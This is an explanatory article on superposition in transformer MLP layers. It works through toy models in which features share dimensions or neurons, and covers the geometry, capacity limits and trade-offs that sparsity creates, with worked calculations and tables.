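# Superposition in the MLP neurons of small transformers

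## What are neurons, features and superposition?

Superposition is a way for a neural network to represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The idea comes from interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a network computes from its weights and internal activity. Many neurons in a language model respond to several seemingly unrelated properties, rather than to a single one such as French text or the end of a sentence, so a person can't understand the model by reading one neuron at a time. Under the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents each property as a pattern over several neurons and each neuron takes part in several patterns, which causes some errors where the patterns overlap.

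Most of the argument concerns the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a component of the transformer, which is the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The easiest way to see what this layer does is to follow one token through a small model.

### One token through a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have used heavily since, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model uses a table to convert each token into a vector of 768 numbers, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The stream then passes through 12 blocks, each with an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP layer, which works on each position separately. Each layer computes a vector and adds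 it to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. After the last block, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

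Write x for the residual stream when it reaches an MLP layer. Leaving aside a rescaling step and a constant added at the end, the layer computes

h = σ(W_in x + b)

x_new = x + W_out h

In GPT-2 small the matrix W_in has 3,072 rows, four times the width of the stream, which is the usual ratio. Each row is a list of 768 weights. The layer multiplies each row by x to get a single number, which is large when x points in the same direction as the row, and adds a constant from b. It then applies the activation function σ to each of the 3,072 numbers separately. The results are the hidden activations h, and each entry of h is the activation of one neuron. W_out has one column of 768 numbers for each neuron. The layer multiplies each column by its neuron's activation and adds the result to the stream, so a neuron with zero activation adds nothing.

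The layer needs σ because without it, W_in and W_out could be replaced by a single 768 by 768 matrix, and the 3,072 neurons would be pointless. The simplest choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. GPT-2 uses a smoother function, GELU, which multiplies a number z by the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z.

| z | −3 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
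| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | −0.004 | −0.159 | −0.154 | 0 | 0.346 | 0.841 | 2.996 |

GELU and ReLU give nearly the same output when the input is far from zero. GELU gives a small negative output when the input is negative but close to zero, so a GELU neuron's output is rarely exactly zero.

Many newer models use a gated neuron called SwiGLU, which multiplies x by two rows of weights, passes one result through a curve much like GELU, and multiplies the curve's output by the other result. Its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so a single neuron can respond in two ways.

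### Features and their directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives examples such as "this text is Python code", "this text is a Bible verse" and "this token is the final token in the phrase 'Eiffel Tower'". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three more precise definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because a mixture of "cat" and "car" would qualify as easily as "cat" does. The second, any concept that people understand, is too narrow because a model that predicts protein structure might rely on a chemical pattern that nobody has named yet. They tentatively settle on the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they concede that this is slightly circular. Since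 there is no agreed definition of a feature, there is also no agreed way to count features when claiming that a model has more of them than neurons.

Most work on superposition also assumes that each feature has a feature direction, meaning a vector in the space of activations. If the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and directions d₁, d₂ and so on, the activation vector is

a = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

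The best-known evidence that models represent features as directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The architecture is another reason to expect features to be directions. Every layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a neuron can pick up a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, but usually can't if the model has encoded it in a more complicated way.

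We can read a feature's strength by taking the dot product of its direction and the vector a. When the feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the result is exactly the feature's strength. When they aren't at right angles, other features also affect the reading. For example, if the directions for "this text is Arabic" and "this text is Python code" are 80 degrees apart, a Python feature of strength 1 produces an Arabic reading of about 0.17 (the cosine of 80 degrees), even if the text contains no Arabic. This false signal is called interference.

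The damage superposition does depends on how often the features are active together. A feature is sparse if it is rarely active, and p is the probability that it is active on a given input. If two independent features each have p = 0.01, both are active on one input in 10,000. Many properties of text occur in 1% of inputs or fewer.

### Why the neurons are special axes

A feature direction may lie along a single neuron or be spread across many. Whether there is reason to expect a feature to align with a single neuron depends on the part of the network.

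A function that acts on each neuron separately, such as ReLU, singles out the neurons as a set of axes, called a privileged basis. Applying the function along different axes can give a different result. For example, if two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same input has coordinates (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves these unchanged, so turning the axes back gives (1, −1) again. Aligning features with neurons also has some advantage, because a neuron that carries a single feature can apply its threshold to that feature alone.

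Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream, where layers only read by multiplying by a matrix and write by adding. We can rotate the whole stream by a matrix R if we apply R to everything the layers write and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from the stream. An MLP layer then computes W_in RᵀRx, which equals W_in x, so the model's predictions stay the same. There is therefore no more reason to expect coordinate 5 of the stream to have a meaning than any other direction.

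Trained models depart somewhat from this design. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates with abnormally large values. They then trained versions that rotated the stream at random whenever a layer read from it or wrote to it. These models learned just as well, and the abnormal coordinates disappeared from the stream. They provisionally attribute these coordinates to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately. The coordinates therefore seem to be a by-product of training that the model doesn't need.

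A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron means, but it doesn't guarantee that features will line up with neurons. A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and one that responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic. The boundary is loose. Nanda would still call a neuron monosemantic if it fired very strongly for one feature and weakly for a number of others. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, describes a clearly polysemantic neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When the researchers generated images to excite this neuron as much as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shape common to all of them. Such neurons make a network much harder to trace, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings,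 the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

### Two kinds of superposition

Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by using nearly perpendicular directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. If the features outnumber the neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic. Superposition is therefore one possible explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons, but not the only one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that even exactly perpendicular features produce polysemantic neurons when their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes.

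Shi and colleagues also tighten the definition by requiring, in addition to overlapping directions, that a decoder of a stated kind can recover each feature to within a stated error. Without this requirement, a network that had scrambled its features beyond recovery would count as storing them.

This packing could happen in two quite different places in a transformer, and Nanda coined a name for each. Bottleneck superposition occurs in a linear space that is narrower than the number of features, such as the residual stream. It is unsurprising there because, with 50,000 possible tokens and 768 dimensions, the stream almost has to hold more features than dimensions. The pressure also grows with depth. Elhage and colleagues (2021) calculated that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLP layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later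 layers.

Neuron superposition occurs when h, the activations of an MLP layer after the nonlinear function, represents more features than the layer has neurons. Nanda associates bottleneck superposition with storage and neuron superposition with computation, and expects neuron superposition to be harder for a model to manage, but leaves open whether it is in practice. A single neuron shows why it might be harder. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives two features, f₁ and f₂, and computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 0.5). Either feature alone, at strength 1, gives an activation of 0.5, but both together give 1.5, which is more than the sum of their separate activations. The effect of f₁ therefore depends on f₂, whereas in the residual stream contributions add up, so one feature disturbs the reading of another by the same amount whatever else is present.

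The residual stream can have superposition even when the neurons have none, though people often confuse the two kinds. If each of the 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small were perfectly monosemantic, there would be no neuron superposition. But the layer would still write 3,072 features into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, where their directions could not all be perpendicular. Evidence of superposition in the residual stream therefore does little to establish whether the neurons are polysemantic.

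### From distributed representations to the dog neurons

The idea that a concept might be a pattern over many neurons is much older than the transformer. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace it to Paul Smolensky's chapter on the neural and conceptual interpretation of neural network models in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a founding collection of modern neural network research. The collection's editors and their collaborators favoured distributed representation. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, contrasts this with the local view that individual neurons correspond to interpretable variables.

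"Distributed" can mean at least two things. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates them with an example that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe published in 1989. Suppose a network must represent objects that have one of four shapes and one of four colours, using neurons that are either on or off. A local code uses 16 neurons, one for each combination of shape and colour. A compositional code uses eight, four for shape and four for colour, and represents each object by turning on one of each. A dense code needs only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have 16 possible states.

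Both of the smaller codes spread an object over several neurons, but only the dense one involves superposition in Olah's sense. It is also the most fragile. If one object activates neurons 1 and 2 and another activates neurons 2 and 3, showing both at once activates all three, which is the pattern for a third object. The compositional code has a milder weakness. It can show that red, blue, circle and square are all present, but not whether the circle is the red one. In Olah's view, composition and superposition compete for the same space, because the more freely features combine, the fewer of them a given number of neurons can hold. Sparse features allow a compromise because most combinations never occur.

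Olah and colleagues named the hypothesis and gave its first example in 2020. In one of the middle layers of InceptionV1, they found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. They expected to find another car neuron in the next layer, but the network instead spread the car feature across a number of neurons that mainly seemed to detect dogs. (These are different neurons from the one for cat faces and car fronts.) They noted that the network already had a clean car detector before this mixing, so the mixing could not be a mere failure to tell cars from dogs. They suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, because a later layer can still recover the dog feature.

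This example is suggestive, but it comes from one circuit in one vision model. The explanation that the model was saving neurons was a conjecture, which researchers reopened in 2026. Nobody had counted the features in that layer and shown that they outnumbered the neurons. Two years after *Zoom In*, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they knew of no unambiguous demonstration of feature superposition in any neural network. To get one, they built very small networks and used artificial data, so that they knew every feature in advance.

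## When does a narrow layer hold more features than it has dimensions?

The main model in *Toy Models of Superposition* compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and then tries to restore the list. The input x has n entries, one for each feature. Elhage and colleagues generated the entries at random, so that each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise has a strength between 0 and 1, with all strengths equally likely. A matrix W with n columns but only m rows, where m is smaller than n, compresses x into a hidden vector h. The transpose of the same matrix expands h again:

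h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every feature direction, b shifts each of these readings up or down, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

L = I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. It reflects the fact that a real model loses more by getting some features wrong than others.

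The hidden vector h has no neurons. Its entries are plain weighted sums, and the only ReLU acts after the expansion, when each number already belongs to a single feature. As with the residual stream, rotating h changes no output, so the model represents bottleneck superposition and its results don't automatically apply to an MLP layer. (Elhage and colleagues also trained models with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which behave differently.)

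### Two features in one dimension

A model with two equally important features and a one-dimensional hidden layer could keep one feature and drop the other, or it could use the weights 1 and −1 to store both in h = x₁ − x₂.

Suppose feature 1 has strength 0.6 and feature 2 is inactive. Then h is 0.6, the two readings are 0.6 and −0.6, and ReLU turns them into 0.6 and 0, which match the true strengths. The packed code also works when only feature 2 is active, or neither, but it fails when both are. With strengths 0.6 and 0.4, h is 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, so each output is too low by 0.4, the smaller of the two strengths. The total squared error is twice the square of the smaller strength. When both features are active with uniform strengths, that square averages 1/6, so the average error is 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss of the packed code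 is p²/3.

If the model drops feature 2 instead, it restores feature 1 perfectly but can only use b to guess a constant value for feature 2. The best guess is the mean, p/2, so the expected loss is the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. Packing has the lower loss when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Expected loss | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pack both features | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
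| Keep one, guess the other | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |

The exact threshold depends on the setup. If both weights can grow in length together, the packed code improves slightly and the threshold rises to about 0.58. In a version analyzed by Shi and colleagues, features are either on or off. The packed code then has a loss of 2p² and dropping a feature has a loss of p, so packing is better when p is below 1/2. This assumes that the model outputs zero for the dropped feature. If it outputs the mean instead, the threshold falls to 1/3. In all these versions, the loss from packing shrinks as p² and the loss from dropping a feature shrinks only as p, so packing's relative advantage grows as features become sparser. At p = 0.01, the packing loss in the table is about a hundredth of the loss from dropping a feature.

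The threshold also depends on importance. If feature 2 has importance I, with I no larger than 1, the same arithmetic gives a threshold of 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 0.16 when feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1. A less important feature has to be sparser to be stored alongside a more important one, because storing it also degrades the more important one.

Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off by training ten models at each combination of importance, from 0.1 to 10, and p, from 1 down to 0.01. They discarded the worst of each ten and averaged the others. The map has a region where the model drops the extra feature, one where it stores both, and one where it keeps only the extra feature. The borders are mostly sharp, and they match those calculated from the losses of the three options. At a border two loss curves cross, so the best weights jump from one arrangement to another.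 Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change in the loose sense of a discontinuous change. The strict sense used in physics requires an infinitely large system.

Those calculations left out a solution that Tom McGrath of DeepMind described in a comment published with the paper. He solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without b. When both features were important and frequently active, the best solution gave them the same weight, about 0.71, so the model output their average for both. This "confused" solution has an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as keeping one feature and outputting the mean of the other. Without b, the model can't output that mean, so dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3 and averaging is better. McGrath also found that some of the transitions were smooth, which explains a blurred area in the trained map.

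### What the ReLU contributes

Without the ReLU, packing two features into one dimension would gain nothing. If the features have weights of 1 and −1 and only feature 1 is active, at strength 0.6, a linear model outputs 0.6 and −0.6 instead of 0.6 and 0. It makes this kind of error whenever either feature is active, so its loss shrinks only in proportion to p, the probability that a feature is active. The loss from dropping a feature shrinks at the same rate.

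The argument extends to any number of features. For a linear model whose features are independent and have mean zero and equal variance, the loss is proportional to

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The left-hand sum is the loss from failing to represent features, and the right-hand sum is the loss from interference. Suppose all features are equally important and every direction has length 1. Shi and colleagues show that the interference for n such directions in m dimensions is at least n(n − m)/m. Keeping m perpendicular features and dropping the rest gives a loss of only n − m. With five features in two dimensions, representing all five gives a loss of at least 7.5, while dropping three gives a loss of 3. Shorter directions reduce the interference, but representing more than m features still never gives a lower total loss than dropping the extra ones. The best linear model therefore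 keeps the m most important features, which is essentially principal component analysis, the standard method for summarising data along a few directions.

With the ReLU, it helps to split the loss by the number of active features. If features are sparse enough, most inputs have at most one active feature. When no feature is active, only positive entries of b add to the loss. When one is active, any negative interference on the others adds nothing to the loss because the ReLU removes it. A negative entry in b can also cancel small positive interference. It weakens the true signals as well, but longer feature directions in the trained models compensated for this. The remaining interference is among features that are active together, which rarely happens.

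Functions other than ReLU can also do this. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) analyses a similar model that omits b and replaces ReLU with an odd power, such as a cube. Cubing leaves a reading of 1 unchanged but shrinks false signals of 0.3 and −0.3 to 0.027 and −0.027.

This dependence on nonlinearity also affects how researchers look for features. In the packed pair, the best linear readout of either feature explains half of its variance, no matter how sparse the features are. The fraction explained by the ReLU readout approaches one as p falls. A researcher who used only linear readouts would conclude that the model had stored each feature badly.

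### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in larger models, where features can share dimensions in many more ways. They compressed 20 features into five dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the model represented only the five most important. As the features became sparser, the model represented additional ones by having the less important features share dimensions, while the most important still had dimensions of their own. At high sparsity, every feature shared its dimensions with others. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

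With five features and two dimensions, the model at p = 1 represents the two most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At p = 0.2, the top four form two opposed pairs, each like the 1 and −1 of the previous example. At p = 0.1, the model represents all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds a positive false signal of 0.31 times its strength to each neighbour, which the ReLU can't remove unless b offsets it.

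To measure how much room each feature gets, they defined its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others gets 1. In an opposed pair, each feature gets 1/(1 + 1), or half a dimension. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have pairwise dot products of −1/2, so each feature gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3.

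Elhage and colleagues then trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As they varied p, the average number of dimensions per feature did not change smoothly. It stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range, because the models packed features in opposed pairs. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at a handful of fractions, and each fraction corresponds to a shape:

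| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons confined to a sphere settle when they repel one another. The toy model's loss resembles the electrons' energy because it is lower when feature directions are far apart. Larger arrangements often split into separate shapes in perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in a plane and a pair along the remaining axis. Each feature in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair gets 1/2, for a total of three dimensions. The two groups don't interfere with each other.

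The triangle packing loses accuracy when more than one feature is active. With one active, the readings on the other two are negative and the ReLU removes them, so the output is exact. With two active at strength 1, the model outputs 1/2 for both. With all three active at equal strength, the directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no feature is active. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could tell these last two cases apart.

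Small changes in the data can replace one shape with another. Starting from a regular pentagon at p = 0.05, Elhage and colleagues varied how often one of the features was active. The other features moved away from it when it was active more often and closer when it was active less often. Once it was about 2.5 times sparser than the others, the best arrangement became two opposed pairs, with the sparse feature dropped. Training often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so they fit each model several times and kept the best result. In larger models, individual features also jumped from one fraction of a dimension to another during training, and the loss dropped suddenly with each jump.

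Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results, so a bug probably didn't cause them. The shapes may still be peculiar to this model. Elhage and colleagues say that some of this structure seems "too elegant to be true", and they are much more confident that superposition occurs in real networks than that this geometry does.

### Features that occur together

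The results so far assume independent features, but the properties of real text are correlated. Elhage and colleagues tested two extremes: groups of features that were always active together, and groups in which only one feature could be active at a time. In the second case, the trained models placed the features in opposite directions. This arrangement adds the least error because an opposed pair fails only when both features are active.

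The models did the opposite with features that are always active together. Where there was room, they gave these features perpendicular directions. In one model with two groups of ten features and ten dimensions, the directions were close to perpendicular within each group, and nearly all the overlap was between groups. Where there wasn't room, the models placed such features side by side. If even that raised the loss too much, they merged the features into a single direction and stored only their sum. With three pairs of such features in two dimensions, the model merged none of the pairs at p below about 0.05, and all three at about p = 0.25 and above.

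*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) develops the idea, suggested by merging, that some overlap is useful. If two features usually occur together and point in similar directions, interference from each one moves the other's reading in the right direction. When the features' values vary along no more than m independent directions, even a linear model can arrange them so that inactive features receive no false signal. In one experiment with correlated features and a ReLU, a narrow model placed the features in a circle, much as principal component analysis would. Models with six or more dimensions used opposed pairs instead, and the directions became nearly perpendicular as the width approached the number of features. These results correct the 2022 picture, in which interference is mainly a nuisance to filter out. They also make geometry harder to interpret, since two directions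 may be close because the features are related or because the model had too few dimensions to separate them.

### Dimensions as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the problem as one of dividing a limited budget. They define the capacity of a feature as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity equals the dimensionality defined by Elhage and colleagues, with the numerator and denominator both multiplied by |wᵢ|². The capacities of all features provably add up to at most m, so training has to divide m units of capacity among n features, each of which can use at most one unit.

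When capacity is divided to minimize loss, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. Otherwise the model could do better by moving capacity from one feature to another. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this shared rate when the feature already has nearly a full dimension. It gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less. Whether any features share a dimension depends on whether returns diminish. If each increase in capacity helps more than the last, giving one feature a whole dimension is better than splitting it between two.

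To calculate the returns, Scherlis and colleagues used a different toy model, in which m units that square their inputs estimate a weighted sum of the squares of n features. Whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, a measure of how often a variable takes extreme values, which is 3 for a normal distribution. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, each feature gets a full dimension or none. Above 3, features within a certain range of importance share. Sparsity raises kurtosis, because a feature that is almost always zero takes an extreme value whenever it is active. If a feature is active with probability p and uniform around zero when active, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), so sharing begins when p falls below 0.6. That is close to the 4/7 in the two-feature example, but probably by coincidence, because the models are so different.

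The range also widens quickly as p falls. If k is the kurtosis, the most important sharing feature can be up to (k − 1)/2 times as important as the least important one. This limit is 8.5 at p = 0.1 and nearly 90 at p = 0.01.

This explains why the ReLU model gives many features either a whole dimension or none, but the two models don't match completely. In the squaring model, capacity rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as a feature becomes more important, but in the ReLU model it tends to stick at 1/2, where features form opposed pairs. With six features in three dimensions, the ReLU model kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest, which never happened in the squaring model. Shi and colleagues add that capacity describes only the geometry of W. It doesn't establish how accurately a decoder can recover a feature or whether the network uses it.

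The budget does explain why features form regular shapes such as pairs, triangles and pentagons. Scherlis and colleagues proved that whenever a model uses its whole budget, its features must fall into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, with the directions in each group spread evenly. Each of these shapes is such a group. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) proved nearly the same theorem in a different way and tested whether models do use the whole budget. They trained the ReLU model 3,200 times with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and p from 1 down to 0.01. The capacities added up to almost exactly m throughout.

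The theorem does not fully determine a group's shape. A group with one more feature than dimensions must be a regular simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron, if all its directions have the same length, but larger groups can take many forms. The small departures from full use came mostly at high sparsity, where some features spread over several subspaces. This weakens the case for cleanly separated groups in language models, because the sparsest setting in these runs, p = 0.01, is ordinary for a property of text.

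### Thousands of features

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of ReLU model on 10,000 features, of which 50 were active at a time on average. All the features were equally important and equally frequent, yet narrow models split them into a represented group, with directions of substantial length, and a group with almost none. Even these narrow models represented more features than they had dimensions. As the width grew, the fraction of features represented rose continuously until all of them were included.

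The width m needed to fit all n features is roughly proportional to E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. If we treat the overlaps between directions as random, the reading of an inactive feature picks up about E small false signals, whose sum behaves like noise with a variance proportional to E/m. To keep nearly all inactive features at zero, the model needs a negative bias b well beyond the typical size of this noise. The required b² grows with log(n/E), and the same b distorts active features. When m is much smaller than E log(n/E), this distortion adds more error than dropping the feature would. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the formula gives about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor.

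In models much narrower than this width, the loss comes mainly from dropped features, so it grows in proportion to E and extra width barely reduces it. In much wider models, the loss comes from interference, falling as 1/m and growing roughly as E². When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the models represented the frequent ones first. Their total loss was lower, but they needed more width to represent every feature.

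These results limit packing much more tightly than geometry alone, which allows exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. If every feature is active with a fixed probability p, adding features also increases the number active at once. Substituting E = pn into the formula gives about 1/(p log(1/p)) features per dimension, again up to a constant. That is about 22 at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001. Elhage and colleagues derived a limit of this form in 2022 from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list from a small number of measurements. In the newer work, models trained by ordinary methods follow the same scaling.

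*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves related limits for a simpler task, in which features are either on or off and the ReLU readout only has to identify which are on, not recover their exact strengths. If the active features are chosen at random and the directions are spread evenly with small overlaps, the readout succeeds with high probability for up to about m/log n active features. If it must succeed for every possible combination, the limit falls to about √m, even for the best-spread directions the paper studies. With m = 768 dimensions and n = 50,000 features, and ignoring constants, that is about 70 active features in the random case and 28 in the worst case. The paper proves that suitable directions and thresholds exist, but not that training would find them.

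The gap between the two cases matters because some features in text often occur together, and such a group could exceed the limit even if the average input stays well within it. A program that searches for the sparsest list of features consistent with h can handle every combination of k active features with a width of about k log(n/k), whereas Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout needs nearly k². But an MLP layer can't run such a search in one step, because it can only multiply h by a matrix, add constants and apply its activation function.

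## What changes when the packed layer is made of neurons?

The linear bottleneck could store two features in one number because that number could be negative. The activation of a ReLU neuron can't be. Suppose a neuron uses the same weights, 1 and −1:

h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Feature 1 at strength 0.6 gives h = 0.6. Feature 2 at strength 0.6 gives h = 0, which is also the activation when neither feature is active, so no readout can recover feature 2 from h. A GELU neuron's activation is a little below zero when only feature 2 is active, so a later layer could detect the feature but would get almost no information about its strength.

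A single ReLU readout still can't isolate feature 1 when both features have positive weights. Suppose the features are binary, with feature 1 alone giving h = 1 and feature 2 alone giving h = 2. The activation distinguishes them, but any readout of the form ReLU(ah + c) that is 0 at h = 0 and 1 at h = 1 is at least 2 at h = 2. The readout for feature 1 is therefore at least twice as large when only feature 2 is active as when only feature 1 is.

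A large positive bias restores the ±1 code. With feature strengths between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ + 1 is never negative, so a neuron that computes h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) passes this value through unchanged. The readouts ReLU(h − 1) and ReLU(1 − h) then recover the two features as before. But this neuron is linear over its whole input range, so it does nothing that a dimension of the residual stream couldn't do.

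### Three features in two neurons

Two neurons can hold three binary features without negative activations. Feature 1 activates neuron 1, feature 2 activates neuron 2, and feature 3 activates both, so the three activation patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The readouts are

r₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

r₂ = ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

r₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

| Active features | h₁, h₂ | r₁, r₂, r₃ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
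| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Correct |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | Correct |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | Correct |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | Correct |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | Reads as feature 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 0, 2 | Finds both, feature 3 too strong |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | Finds both, feature 3 too strong |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 0, 3 | Finds only feature 3 |

Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it responds equally to features 1 and 3, but the readouts are exact when at most one feature is active. The serious failure is in the fifth row, where features 1 and 2 together produce exactly the pattern for feature 3.

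If the features are equally important and each is active with probability p, the expected squared error of this code is 5p² + p³. The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a neuron each and output the mean for feature 3, which has an error of p − p². Sharing is better when p is below about 0.16. In two linear dimensions, the triangle arrangement represents the same three binary features with an error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³, so sharing is better when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.01, the choice to share matters much more than the choice between neurons and linear dimensions, because the error is 0.0005 with neurons, 0.00015 with the triangle and 0.0099 without sharing.

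Negative incoming weights make up some of the difference. Suppose feature 1 also has a weight of −1 into neuron 2, and feature 2 has a weight of −1 into neuron 1. Each feature still activates only its own neuron when it is active alone. When both are active, they cancel, so the network misses both but doesn't falsely detect feature 3. The error becomes 4p² − 2p³, and the threshold rises to about 0.22.

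The incoming weights of the three features are now (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The third vector is at right angles to the other two, so in a linear layer there would be no interference between feature 3 and the other two features. After the ReLU, however, the activation patterns are still (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the third is 45 degrees from each of the others. Unlike in the bottleneck, we therefore can't calculate interference in a layer of neurons from the angles between weight vectors alone.

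The code is exact only for binary features. If feature 3 has strength 0.6, both neurons have activation 0.6 and r₃ is only 0.2. No other weights and bias fix this, because a single ReLU can't, for every strength s, output s when the activations are (s, s) and 0 when they are (s, 0) or (0, s). The correct output is the smaller of h₁ and h₂, but calculating it takes another layer of neurons.

### Which codes training finds

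Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in trained networks after they added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their earlier model:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The networks had ten features and five neurons, and each feature was 0.75 times as important as the one before. Such small networks often got stuck during training, so for each level of sparsity the researchers trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

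| Probability p that a feature is active | Features with their own neuron | Features that share | Neurons they share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.5 and above | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| About 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In the second row, the weights of the sharing features have the form just described, with two features pointing in opposite directions and a third perpendicular to both. The range extends well above the threshold of 0.22 for binary features. One likely reason is that the strengths here were uniform between 0 and 1, so features do less harm when they are active together. The same change raised the threshold for the ±1 code.

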